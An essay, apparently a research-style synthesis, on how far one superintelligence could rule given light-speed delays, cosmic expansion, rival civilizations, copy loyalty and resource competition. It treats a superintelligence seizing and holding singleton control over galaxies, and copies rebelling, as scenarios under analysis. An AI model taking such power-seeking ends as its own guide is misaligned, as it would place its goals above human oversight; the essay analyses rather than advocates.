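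## How large a region could one superintelligence rule?

No signal travels faster than light, and this limits the size of a single mind much more tightly than the size of a single government. The parts of a mind have to exchange information during each thought, whereas those of a government only have to learn of trouble in time to stop it.

### How far a mind or a government can stretch

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while transistors switch billions of times, so a machine might think a million times faster than a person. Light travels only 300 meters in what such a machine would experience as a second. If its parts worked together as closely as those of a brain, it would have to fit on a small campus. If it were spread over the whole Earth, its parts would be more like people who wait a day or two for each reply.

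| Round trip for a signal | Actual time | Time felt by a mind a million times faster than a human | Time felt by a mind a trillion times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the far side of Earth, along the surface | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days | Far too short to notice |
| Across the Milky Way | 200,000 years | 200 billion years | 6 seconds |
| To Andromeda | 5 million years | 5 trillion years | Under 3 minutes |

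The last column matters because minds in Dyson's scheme slow down as they cool. By his scaling rule, a mind at the de Sitter temperature would need about 4 × 10²⁴ years for one moment of thought. Signals could cross a galaxy many times in that period, so a single mind could in principle be as large as a galaxy if it kept its parts from drifting away. But rivals will probably settle who owns the galaxy much earlier, while minds are still fast and therefore small.

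A government can tolerate longer delays. In the 1780s a letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, and the East India Company kept control of Bengal by appointing governors who could act without asking London first. Bostrom allows for this kind of rule, writing that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and may contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

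How fast a rebellion can grow limits how large a region a government can rule. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate that machines starting with one square kilometer of solar panels could take Mercury apart in 31 years and turn half of it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The growth is exponential because each new collector supplies energy for mining more of the planet. If rebels did the same around another star, news of the rebellion would travel at the speed of light and the government's forces at 80 percent of it. The forces would arrive before the rebels finished only if they started from within about 14 light-years.

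About 50 stars lie that close to the Sun. If stars were as common everywhere in the Milky Way as they are near the Sun, a government of the galaxy would need about 5 billion garrisons, and each would have to decide for itself when to attack. Such a government could be effective only as long as the garrisons stayed loyal.

### The reachable universe

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much of the universe a civilization starting from Earth could ever affect. The limit is the cosmic horizon, which he puts 16.5 billion light-years away. It encloses about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those we can observe. On average, three of these galaxies pass out of reach every year.

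Ord sees little reason to hurry. Delaying a million years would lose 0.02 percent of the galaxies, and even a billion years would lose only about 20 percent. Waiting one year would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by one part in 5 billion.

Speed matters much more, because the number of galaxies within reach grows as the cube of the distance. Travelers who averaged a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as travelers near light speed. At any constant speed, they would arrive at half of their reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and at 99 percent within 100 billion, while many stars were still shining.

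Armstrong and Sandberg argue that launching such an expansion would take few resources. They imagine a self-copying machine of 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. A fixed launcher, such as a long row of electromagnets, would bring it up to speed, so it would need fuel only for braking. Braking from 80 percent of the speed of light with a fusion rocket would require a launch mass of about 15 tonnes.

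Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes at that speed could reach about 760 million galaxies. Sending two to each would take 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun radiates in an hour. Powering the launches would take six hours if the collectors captured a third of the Sun's energy and the launcher wasted half of that. Ord's figures imply about 10 billion galaxies at the same speed. His count is higher mainly because he assumes that travelers stop and accelerate again, while Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast all the way and lose speed as space expands. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies.

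The estimate depends heavily on the replicator's mass. If it were 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the launch would take 11,400 years of the same swarm's output instead of six hours. That is still a short time for a civilization planning to cross billions of light-years.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. At 99 percent of the speed of light, a collision with a dust grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy a probe, so they allow 40 probes for each galaxy. They warn that ten times as much dust would make it difficult to leave the Local Group. But by their own formula, even with that much dust, about 14 probes would be enough for a galaxy a billion light-years away, although the most distant galaxies would need hundreds of trillions.

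### Expansion separates rulers from their colonies

A civilization can settle galaxies that it can never hear from again. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance that light can still cover as a budget. Call it R, about 16.6 billion light-years in today's distances. Settlers who travel to distance d at a fraction v of the speed of light use up d/v of the budget, and each later signal between the colony and home uses up another d. The farthest colony that can exchange n signals with home is therefore at the distance where

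d/v + nd = R

Since volume grows as the cube of distance, the share of all colonies that lie within that distance is

1 / (1 + vn)³

Combining this with Ord's count of galaxies gives:

| Speed of expansion, as a share of the speed of light | Galaxies eventually settled | Share that can signal home | Share that can signal home and get a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 million | 75% | 58% |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 30% | 13% |
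| 80% | 10 billion | 17% | 6% |
| Nearly 100% | 20 billion | 13% | 4% |

A ruler that expands faster stays in contact with more colonies, but they are a smaller share of the total. The number that can signal home rises from about 15 million when expansion is at a tenth of the speed of light to 2.5 billion when it is near the speed of light.

Nearby colonies could talk for much longer. Olson calculates that the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 signals with NGC 300, a galaxy just outside the Local Group, 6 million light-years away. Since he counts signals in each direction separately, that is about 1,400 questions, each with an answer. A colony in the Perseus-Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, would get about 35.

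Ord calculates that the Local Group will be unable to affect any other group of galaxies after about 150 billion years, though other estimates range from 100 to 175 billion. He divides the history of the universe at that point into an era of connection and an era of isolation. Travelers moving at 2 percent of the speed of light would be unable to leave the Local Group after about 80 billion years.

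According to Krauss and Starkman, in about 150 billion years expansion will have stretched light from beyond the local supercluster more than 5,000-fold, and it will stretch it by the same factor again every 150 billion years after that. Messages would be stretched too, so at 5,000-fold an hour of news would take seven months to receive. By their estimate, after a little more than two trillion years even gamma rays would have wavelengths longer than the diameter of the cosmic horizon, and no instrument could detect them.

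Krauss and Starkman assume that the local supercluster will stay together, but Ord notes that gravity binds the Milky Way only to the other 54 members of the Local Group. The final islands are therefore smaller than Krauss and Starkman suggest. Communication within an island can continue indefinitely. All of this assumes that dark energy doesn't fade.

Each island could then have its own singleton, as Bostrom's definition allows, even if no singleton had defeated or met another. A civilization could move to a larger island before contact ended. Ord mentions, for example, the Virgo cluster, which has about 1,000 galaxies.

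### Would other civilizations get there first?

These limits assume that the rest of the reachable universe is empty. Hanson, Martin and colleagues argue otherwise in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They model "grabby" civilizations, which expand steadily, visibly change the regions they control, and prevent others like them from arising there.

The model starts from the puzzle of why our civilization appeared so early. Suppose life has to pass n hard steps to produce a civilization, and each step usually takes longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time T is then proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95 percent of stars outlive the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000, so most civilizations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues explain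 our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that arises independently has to do so before then.

Their model has three parameters:

- The power n describes how steeply the chance of a new civilization rises with time. Hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced, so the gaps in Earth's history suggest how many there were. The 1.1 billion years that Earth will remain habitable for complex life imply about 4 steps, and the 400 million years before life first appeared imply about 12. Hanson and colleagues take 6 as their middle value for n.
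- A time constant sets how common such civilizations are. They estimate it by treating humanity's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin.
- The expansion speed comes from our not seeing any. Light from a civilization that started a billion light-years away and spread at half the speed of light would arrive a billion years before its settlers did, ignoring the expansion of space. At 90 percent of the speed of light, the gap would be only 110 million years. An empty sky is therefore much less surprising if they expand quickly.

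With these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume. If our descendants became one, they would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, that is a sphere with a radius of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years, which contains less than a thousandth of the volume that light could reach. If they are right, neighbors will limit a superintelligence's territory long before the expansion of the universe does. Even a colony at the edge of the largest such region could exchange about nine signals with home before losing contact.

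A superintelligence with neighbors would also lose more territory by starting late. Suppose that the borders will form 230 million light-years away and that everyone expands at half the speed of light. Starting 10 million years late would then reduce its territory by about 3 percent, compared with 0.2 percent in an empty universe.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) proposes that human-like life was more likely than the model implies. On this view, humans appeared late in Earth's habitable period because conditions didn't suit them until then. The paper doesn't claim to have disproved hard steps, but if there were few or none, the date of our appearance would look much less unusual and the argument for a deadline would be much weaker.

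Others explain our early arrival by arguing that planets around small, long-lived stars are poor places for life, because the stars flare or because one side of the planet always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if nearly all such planets are unsuitable, including ocean worlds, where many of these problems matter less.

The speed estimate depends on grabby civilizations being easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without using enough energy for telescopes to detect. Ord adds that a patient civilization could delay all visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer warn anyone outside its territory. Hanson and colleagues accept that their estimate would fail if the changes civilizations make were subtle. Civilizations could then be expanding slowly, and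 astronomers might see the edges of their territories as faint arcs.

Inferences from humanity's date are also fragile, because it is a single observation. So although the model gives good reason to doubt that one superintelligence will inherit the whole reachable universe, its figures for territory and meeting times could easily be wrong. The territory figures also assume that civilizations stop expanding where they meet, but the model doesn't predict whether they will make peace or fight.

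### Would distant copies stay loyal?

A superintelligence can't supervise its distant colonies, but it could send copies of itself to run them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve complex goals almost perfectly and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Human institutions drift because people die and their successors understand things differently, whereas a machine institution could keep exact records of its goals, and even of the minds that set them.

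The basic method is error correction. Suppose that a colony stores 21 copies of a description of its goals. Each copy takes up 100 terabytes, the amount that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for the connections in a human brain. Each bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a century. Once a century, a machine compares the copies and sets every bit to the majority value. An error survives only if at least 11 copies have the same bit wrong at once. The chance that any error survives in 10 billion years is about 3 in 100,000.

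The calculation holds only if errors are independent. A saboteur, or a flaw in the machine that compares the copies, could change all 21 at once. Even a perfectly preserved goal can be interpreted in different ways. "Protect people" leaves open which new kinds of mind count as people, so two colonies with identical records could answer differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest consulting stored versions of the original minds about such questions. That would help, but those minds might answer differently depending on how each colony explained a situation they had never imagined.

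A civilization's goals are also more likely to change if every colony sends out the next one, because they may pass through thousands of generations. If each step carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a lasting change, the chance of at least one such change is 63 percent after 1,000 steps. The probes Armstrong and Sandberg describe fly directly to their targets, so only one or two steps separate any colony from home, and the same risk per step gives a total of 0.2 percent at most. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that direct launches would make an expansion easier to control centrally.

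Even perfect copies might not cooperate. A superintelligence that wants as many paperclips as possible can trust its copy to want the same. But if it wants to survive and rule, its copy will want that for itself, and the two will be rivals.

Olson considers a ruler that cares only about its home planet. It gains nothing from colonies that can't signal home, so it has no reason to settle most of the region it could reach. Expansion continues beyond that point if each colony has its own reasons to settle the next galaxy. This can happen however the colonies' goals change, which suggests that the farthest colonies are the least likely to serve a distant ruler.

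Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a group of dissidents could also set off for the edge of the reachable universe so fast that nobody would ever catch it. A ruler could prevent this only by getting there first, so they suggest that it might station "police probes" in most of the reachable universe, even if it had no other use for the galaxies.

Ord expects the era of connection to be the dangerous one, since a war or a new ideology in one place can still spread to others. An episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast suggests that humanity may want to agree on some rules for all its descendants while it still lives on or near one planet. Colonies could also use this era to compare their goals and correct one another. After it ends, the other colonies are safe from one that goes wrong but can't correct it.

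A careful civilization could use error correction to eliminate almost all copying mistakes, but drift is more likely where goals need interpretation or where copies want power for themselves. If galaxies are hard to conquer, a rebel colony would struggle to take over loyal ones, but they would also struggle to retake it. A superintelligence with a simple, impersonal goal could therefore keep its colonies loyal for a very long time, while one with complex or selfish goals would probably leave behind many related but independent powers.

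### One survivor per what?

The sole survivor on a planet could be a single mind, though it would be slow by machine standards if it spread over the whole surface. In a galaxy still full of bright stars, the survivor would have to be a government of many minds, because a thought that needed a reply from the far side would take 200,000 years.

A group or cluster of galaxies is the largest region that one superintelligence could rule indefinitely. Signals can always travel between its galaxies, and no rival from outside can reach it once the era of isolation begins. The Local Group will merge into a single galaxy within about 450 billion years, after which one ruler for the group would also be one ruler for the galaxy.

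A whole reachable region can only be united temporarily, or in the sense that its colonies share goals. Colonies that share goals but have lost contact are not a singleton, because a singleton must be able to stop threats anywhere in its domain, and they can't stop threats to one another. If each final island held 55 galaxies, as the Local Group does, the largest territory that Hanson and colleagues predict would break up into about half a million islands. Each island could have its own singleton, even if all the singletons ran the same program.

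## Would rivals waste what physics allows?

A superintelligence with an island of galaxies to itself could use its matter as slowly and carefully as thermodynamics permits. Rivals that still share a region may not be able to. Saving energy for the distant future helps a superintelligence only if it still controls that energy then, and any energy it uses to get ahead of a neighbor is no longer available for thought.

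### Waiting for the cold

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that most advanced civilizations are dormant. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers. Since erasing a bit takes less energy in the cold, a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should gather matter early and then do almost nothing until the universe has cooled. This would also explain why astronomers see no aliens.

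With a cosmological constant, the background radiation will cool by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 16.6 billion years. Cooling from 2.7 kelvin to the de Sitter temperature, a factor of about 10³⁰, will take 69 of these periods, or roughly 1.1 trillion years, though Sandberg and colleagues estimate 1.4 trillion. Each joule will then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today, so the mass of Earth alone could power more computation than the whole observable universe could now. A civilization that started 16.6 billion years early would lose nearly two thirds of the gain.

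Few civilizations could collect the whole gain, because computing produces heat. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilization 330 million light-years across, running on a single watt, would stay at about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin. That is 10¹⁹ times warmer than the de Sitter temperature. To get colder, it would have to use its energy even more slowly. Their figures for a civilization of this size, living on the ordinary matter of a supercluster of galaxies, imply the following:

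| Working temperature | Bits erased per joule, compared with today | Time needed to use all the energy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin | 350,000 times as many | 10³³ years |
| 10⁻⁸ kelvin | 270 million times as many | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years |
| Close to 10⁻³⁰ kelvin | 10³⁰ times as many | About 10¹³² years |

The last row extends far past the evaporation of the largest black holes. If protons last 10³⁷ years, this civilization couldn't run much below a millionth of a kelvin without leaving energy unused when its matter decayed. Its gain would be a few million rather than 10³⁰, and the sky would be cold enough to allow this after about 250 billion years.

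### Does anyone need to sleep?

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that civilizations have no reason to stay idle until the universe cools. Cold surroundings are valuable because, under the Landauer limit, dumping entropy into them takes less energy. But a computer can also dump entropy into any matter that isn't yet as disordered as it could be.

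Heat flowing from a hot block of metal to a cold one can drive an engine, which can erase a memory by moving its entropy into the colder block. This can continue until the blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far the blocks were from their maximum entropy, so the temperature of the sky doesn't matter. Today's universe is full of such temperature differences. If no heat escapes, all the energy remains afterward, and a civilization loses nothing by computing early.

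Patience starts to pay only when everything the civilization controls has reached one temperature. It then has to use the difference between its own warm store and the cooling sky. If the store has temperature T_R and heat capacity C, and the sky has temperature T, the number of bits it can erase is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

Suppose the store is at 100 kelvin and the sky at 10. A greedy civilization that runs its engine right away gets 6.7 units of erasure, where a unit is C/(k ln 2). If it keeps running the engine as the sky cools to 1 kelvin, it gets almost nothing more, because the store is never noticeably warmer than the sky. A patient civilization that waits until the sky reaches 1 kelvin before running its engine gets 94.4 units.

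The reply is correct about the thermodynamics, but the erasures available early are a small part of the total. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a civilization could trap background radiation in huge boxes and push entropy into it. A civilization can therefore compute now, which weakens aestivation as an explanation for why we see no aliens. But a kilogram of matter could power at most 3.5 × 10³⁹ erasures at today's temperature, compared with about 10⁴⁶ at a millionth of a kelvin, so a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should still save nearly all its energy for later. It would also have to seal in its waste heat for hundreds of billions of years. Bennett and colleagues warn that their simple model ignores the limits of insulation and the thinning of the background radiation, either of which could overturn both sides' conclusions.

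The entropy that a computation produces through friction at each step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. A mind that has to think ten times faster to keep up with its rivals therefore produces ten times as much entropy through friction at each step.

### Who can afford to wait?

The value of stored energy grows by a factor of e every 16.6 billion years, so waiting is worthwhile on average only if the risk of losing the store is below about 6 percent per billion years. A sleeper whose neighbors have a 1 percent chance of robbing it in any million years has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of keeping its store for even one billion years, so it should use the energy at once. Waiting makes sense only for someone with no rivals or with extremely good defenses.

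Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilization has solved its internal coordination problems and can hold its territory, and they accept that their hypothesis fails if nobody can reliably protect territory from invasion. They expect sleepers to leave machines on guard, partly to stop latecomers and partly to stop members of the civilization from starting early. A sleeper could also threaten to destroy its own resources if anyone invaded. That would deter an invader that wanted only the resources, but not one that hated what the sleeper planned to do with them.

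Guarding a store of matter may take little of its energy. A typical star turns only about 0.07 percent of its mass into light over its life. If the civilization can convert matter completely into energy, it loses little by letting its stars burn, and its guards can run on starlight that would otherwise escape. Once the era of isolation begins, in about 150 billion years, a sleeping civilization faces threats only from rivals within its own group of galaxies.

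### Burning the cosmic commons

A civilization must own matter before it can wait to use it. Bennett and colleagues point out that a cooling sky makes even inert matter worth taking, because such matter can hold entropy. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, had already explored where a race for territory might lead in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He imagines colonists who land at a star, grow there for a while, and then launch "seeds" toward more distant stars. Nobody can enforce claims to empty stars, so each star belongs to whoever lands first.

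Suppose that a typical colony launches a thousand seeds and two survive. Another line of colonists could leave each star a little sooner, with fewer seeds, so that only slightly more than one survived. That line would move ahead and take the next stars first. Over many generations, the colonists at the frontier would be those that had traded every spare resource for speed. In Hanson's notation, they maximize

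x/T, subject to N/A ≥ 1

where x is the distance between a colony and its offspring, T is the time from one landing to the next, N is the number of seeds each colony launches, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive. At a stable frontier N equals A, so on average exactly one seed per colony survives and all the others die on the way.

Colonists at the frontier would also devote enormous resources to making seeds tougher. If the risk of destruction is the same in every light-year, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed to the square root of the original number. A million seeds that are twice as tough could then replace a trillion ordinary ones, so colonists would use up to a million times more resources on each.

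In this model, waste can occur even if nobody wants it. Colonists who preferred to build lasting civilizations would not be at the frontier, and Hanson expects those who fell behind to inherit their ancestors' tendency to hurry. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

Hanson's model predicts large amounts of unused matter behind the frontier, in forms that can't support rapid growth. He notes that slower colonists might come through later and use it. His paper doesn't estimate what share of resources the race would destroy, and the physics of travel suggests it could range from negligible to enormous. The table gives the launch energy for a 30-gram probe, the mass Armstrong and Sandberg imagined. It compares a probe that brakes by dragging on thin gas with one that carries fuel for a fusion rocket with exhaust at a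 tenth of the speed of light.

| Speed, as a share of the speed of light | Time to travel a million light-years | Launch energy without braking fuel | Launch energy with braking fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,111,000 years | 3 × 10¹⁵ joules | 9 × 10²¹ joules |
| 99% | 1,010,000 years | 2 × 10¹⁶ joules | 5 × 10²⁷ joules |
| 99.9% | 1,001,000 years | 6 × 10¹⁶ joules | 2 × 10³³ joules |
| 99.99% | 1,000,100 years | 2 × 10¹⁷ joules | 6 × 10³⁸ joules |

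For a probe that carries no fuel for braking, going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent of the speed of light takes roughly three times the energy and saves 900 years on a million-year trip. Rivals could all travel at close to the maximum speed and use very little of their resources. If the probe has to carry braking fuel, the same increase in speed takes more than 300,000 times the energy, and a single probe uses as much energy as the Sun emits in 50,000 years. A race between colonists who have to brake with rockets could therefore use up whole stars.

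Selection also needs many generations to work. If probes fly directly from home to their destinations, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, hasty colonizers have only one or two generations to replace patient ones. The reachable universe is also finite, so the race ends. A civilization with long-term plans could race as hard as any other, then start conserving resources once no unclaimed stars remained within reach.

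Rivals can still waste resources after reaching top speed by sending more probes or more warships. Suppose that n equal rivals compete for a galaxy and each gets a share in proportion to what it spends. If one rival spends c and the others spend S in total, its net gain is

c/(c + S) − c

Suppose n rivals compete for a galaxy, and each wins a share equal to its share of their total spending. If one rival spends c and the others together spend S, both measured as fractions of the galaxy's value, that rival gains c/(c + S) − c. The gain is largest when S = (c + S)². If all the rivals spend the same amount, each spends (n − 1)/n² of the galaxy's value. Two rivals together use up half the galaxy's value, and ten use up 90 percent. This assumes that extra spending always wins extra territory, which is true of only some contests.

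### Safe minds think more slowly together

A civilization that owns territory also has to defend it, and machines are safest when they are scattered and always moving. 80,000 Hours therefore lists computing hardware among the things a cautious civilization would keep moving.

Spreading out a mind's hardware slows any thought that needs all of it. A signal would take about three billion times longer to cross a mind spread between two neighboring stars than to cross one the size of Earth.

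How much dispersal matters depends on what the civilization wants. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish goals that separate places can pursue independently, such as happy lives, from goals that require the whole civilization to finish one step before starting the next. Dispersal would severely hinder a single mind working through one very long argument, but it hardly affects a billion separate communities.

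Dispersing hardware slows thought but doesn't increase the energy each step uses, and a patient civilization has plenty of time. In the coldest era Sandberg and colleagues consider, shedding the heat from a single erasure takes 10¹⁷ years, so a signal delay of a few million years would make no difference. The conflict between speed and safety is therefore most serious early on, when a civilization may need to outthink an enemy that has kept its hardware together.

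Moving to avoid attack uses up matter. A habitat that changes its speed by 30 meters per second with a fusion rocket expels about a millionth of its mass. If it does this every million years, it will lose 14 percent of its mass by the time its group of galaxies is isolated, and about two thirds after 1.1 trillion years. Habitats could reduce the loss by pushing against one another with beams of light instead of using rockets.

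*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a guess, with no calculation behind it, that a star system would need about 20 percent of its star's output to withstand an attack by an equal neighbor using all of its own star's output. Even in peacetime, the system would need a permanent shield of debris and constant surveillance, which the post calls a "standing army resource cost". Using 20 percent for defense would still leave most of the star's output for thought, so defense alone wouldn't keep rivals far from the physical limits.

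### Efficient but worthless

Competition could also produce a civilization that comes close to those limits but has nothing worth doing. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes two ways this might happen. Both begin with uploads, which are human minds copied into software.

In the first, uploads start to buy skills they used to provide themselves. An upload hires a module for arithmetic, then another for language, and finally one that makes its decisions. Uploads that keep doing everything themselves lose ground to more efficient competitors. Eventually the economy may consist of modules that work together well without anyone being conscious. Bostrom calls this an uninhabited society, which is rich and technologically advanced but has nobody to benefit from it.

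In the second, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work. Humor, love, art and play helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, partly by displaying their health and skill. Future minds might prove their abilities using fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, and these activities would then give nobody a competitive advantage.

Fast copying makes both outcomes more likely. Human incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. If uploads doubled their numbers every day while the economy doubled every month, each upload's income would fall to about one five-hundred-millionth of its original level in 30 days. Well before that, only uploads that spent everything on work and copying could afford to continue.

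The losers need not die out. Suppose minds who enjoy life start with 99 percent of all wealth, and everyone else's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster. After a thousand years, the first group would own less than half a percent. They may be richer than ever in absolute terms, but Bostrom still considers this a disaster, because the others would have taken nearly all the resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

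He claims only that we have no good reason to assume this won't happen. He proposes that society change what succeeds, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that enjoy their lives. He argues that only a singleton could do this for long. A country or planet that tried it alone would grow more slowly than its neighbors, and the same selection would begin again between societies.

That last step requires the faster-growing society to be able to take something from the slower one, which it can do while unclaimed territory remains. But if all the territory has owners and defense is much easier than attack, a society that devotes itself to poetry can ignore a more productive neighbor. Bostrom's danger is therefore greatest among rivals who share a planet or a solar system, and during the race for empty stars, whose winners would keep their habits for a very long time.

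### Agreements, and the danger of a single ruler

Rivals who foresee this have a strong reason to agree on borders in advance. In the contest between two rivals for a galaxy, each burns a quarter of the galaxy's value and ends up with half the galaxy. They could agree on the same split at the start and burn nothing. Similar agreements could limit how fast minds copy themselves, or commit everyone to waiting until the universe is colder.

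Bostrom also sees some hope if agreement fails and a war follows. Each side would bargain for supporters, and some minds that value more than efficiency would probably join the winning side. The winners could not betray them afterward if advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance, which they might do by letting others inspect and alter their motives. He thinks a singleton could reach the same result without the losses and risk of fighting.

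But a singleton can also waste everything. A ruler that wants only paperclips might turn all its matter into them and compute very little. Another might compute as efficiently as physics allows for a trillion years, but for a goal that nobody else would value. With no competitors, neither would ever have to change.

Suppose competition wastes half of all resources, and half of what survives belongs to minds with worthwhile goals. A quarter of what physics allows then goes to good use. A single ruler that wastes nothing does better on average only if its goal has more than a 25 percent chance of being worthwhile. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives humanity a 10 to 30 percent chance of working out good moral goals for a galactic civilization, so the choice could be close.

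An agreement among several powers would improve on both. If it stopped the burning and half the territory still went to minds with worthwhile goals, a single ruler could match that only with better than even odds of having a good goal. An alliance strong enough to enforce such an agreement forever would itself be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but it could let its members live as they liked within their own borders.

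Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argues that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If that era is the start of interstellar settlement, rivals would have to reach an agreement while they still lived close enough to inspect one another's launch sites, because nobody could catch a cheat's probes once they had left at nearly the speed of light.

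## How much physics must be settled before such forecasts deserve attention?

Rivals who signed such an agreement would bind their descendants for billions of years because of forecasts that nobody then alive could check. Some people think these forecasts are premature because physics is unfinished. Dyson and Ćirković think people can make them now if they state their assumptions. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch object instead that the future depends on knowledge nobody has yet.

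### Should we wait for better physics?

The science journalist John Horgan calls speculation about the ultimate purpose of mind "scientific theology", and Dyson is his favorite practitioner. Horgan enjoys the subject and offers his own speculation in Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?* He points out that power, freedom and love are social goals, which would mean nothing to a mind that had merged with all the others, and guesses that such a mind would wonder where it came from. But the word "theology" implies that better physics wouldn't tell us the purpose of mind. Dyson agreed, writing in 1988 that we can't hope to settle what mind will choose to do once it controls the universe.

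A more practical argument for waiting is that preparing for the wrong ending could be worse than not preparing. A civilization that expects endless cold should save its energy, but one that faces a Big Crunch should use it before the collapse. On this view, nobody should choose a plan until physicists have a complete theory of high-energy physics and know how dark energy behaves.

Waiting for experiments to settle quantum gravity could take too long. The Large Hadron Collider's ring is 27 kilometers around. With magnets of the same strength, a collider would need a ring about 5,000 light-years around to give protons the energy at which quantum gravity should become important. Anyone who could build it would probably have settled thousands of stars already, so the results would come too late to guide that settlement. Physicists may find evidence that is easier to get, but that isn't guaranteed.

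Dyson based his case against waiting on the history of Big Bang theory. In 1948, Ralph Alpher, Robert Herman and George Gamow worked out what the known laws of physics implied about the universe's first minutes. Few physicists took the early universe seriously until 1965, when Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected the radiation left over from it. When Dyson looked for papers on the end of the universe in the late 1970s, he found only a few, written in "an apologetic or jocular style". He thought it better to be too bold than too timid, because even a naive extrapolation of known laws might lead to important new questions. He also rejected what he called a taboo on mixing knowledge with values, since the far future will depend partly on what intelligent beings want.

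His comparison is weak in one respect, because astronomers can measure radiation from the early universe but have no such evidence from the future. Ćirković quotes a book reviewer who objected in 1983 that "theories of the once-only future can be tested only by waiting". Ćirković himself thinks that the laws of physics hardly distinguish between past and future, so there is no theoretical reason to trust them about the past but not the future. He didn't persuade everyone, and one referee asked "What in the world is physical eschatology?" when rejecting one of his manuscripts.

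Like Dyson, Ćirković accepts that nobody can verify that the list of known laws is complete, a point he takes from Popper.

Forecasts of the distant future can be more certain than forecasts of nearer events. Several billion years from now, the Sun will swell to roughly the size of Earth's orbit, and a 1 percent difference in its radius could determine whether Earth evaporates. Astronomers are much surer that nearly all of today's stars will be dead in 10¹⁵ years than they are of Earth's fate.

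### What the discovery of 1998 overturned

We can already see how such forecasts can go wrong. In 1998, astronomers announced evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which few physicists had expected. The table sorts some earlier forecasts that Dyson made or that Ćirković lists.

| Forecast made before 1998 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| The sky will always be full of galaxies | Fails if dark energy is constant, because almost all of them will pass beyond the cosmic horizon |
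| Entropy will keep approaching its maximum without reaching it, so there will be no heat death | Fails in a universe with a cosmic horizon |
| Thinking beings can live for ever on finite energy | Fails if dark energy is constant |
| A closed universe must collapse and an open one must expand for ever | Fails, because dark energy can reverse either outcome |
| The universe will collapse | Now looks very unlikely |
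| The universe will expand for ever | Survives, although its supporters argued from a shortage of matter and didn't know about dark energy |
| The last long-lived stars will burn out in about 10¹⁴ years | Survives |
| Galaxies will fling out most of their stars in about 10¹⁹ years | Survives |
| A black hole as heavy as the Sun will evaporate in about 10⁶⁵ years | Survives, although nobody has seen a black hole evaporate |

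"Survives" means only that the discovery gave no reason to drop the forecast.

Forecasts about stars, galaxies and black holes did much better than forecasts about the universe as a whole. One reason is that matter near the Sun is about a million times denser than dark energy, so dark energy has almost no effect inside a galaxy. Dark energy dominates between clusters of galaxies, where there is very little matter. Another reason is that astronomers can compare billions of stars at different stages of their lives but can observe only one universe.

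Dyson's reasoning about the sky was correct for a universe without dark energy, where the area of sky that each galaxy covers would shrink as 1/t² and exactly offset the growth in the number of visible galaxies. But our universe seems to contain dark energy.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper distinguished conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen", from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. Science mostly produces conditional predictions, and can turn them into reliable long-range prophecies only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive. This is why astronomers can predict eclipses. Biologists can predict the life cycle of an organism for much the same reason, and stars are similar enough for forecasts about them to work. The universe as a whole is neither stationary nor repetitive. The 1998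 discovery refuted one of Dyson's premises but left his conditional predictions intact.

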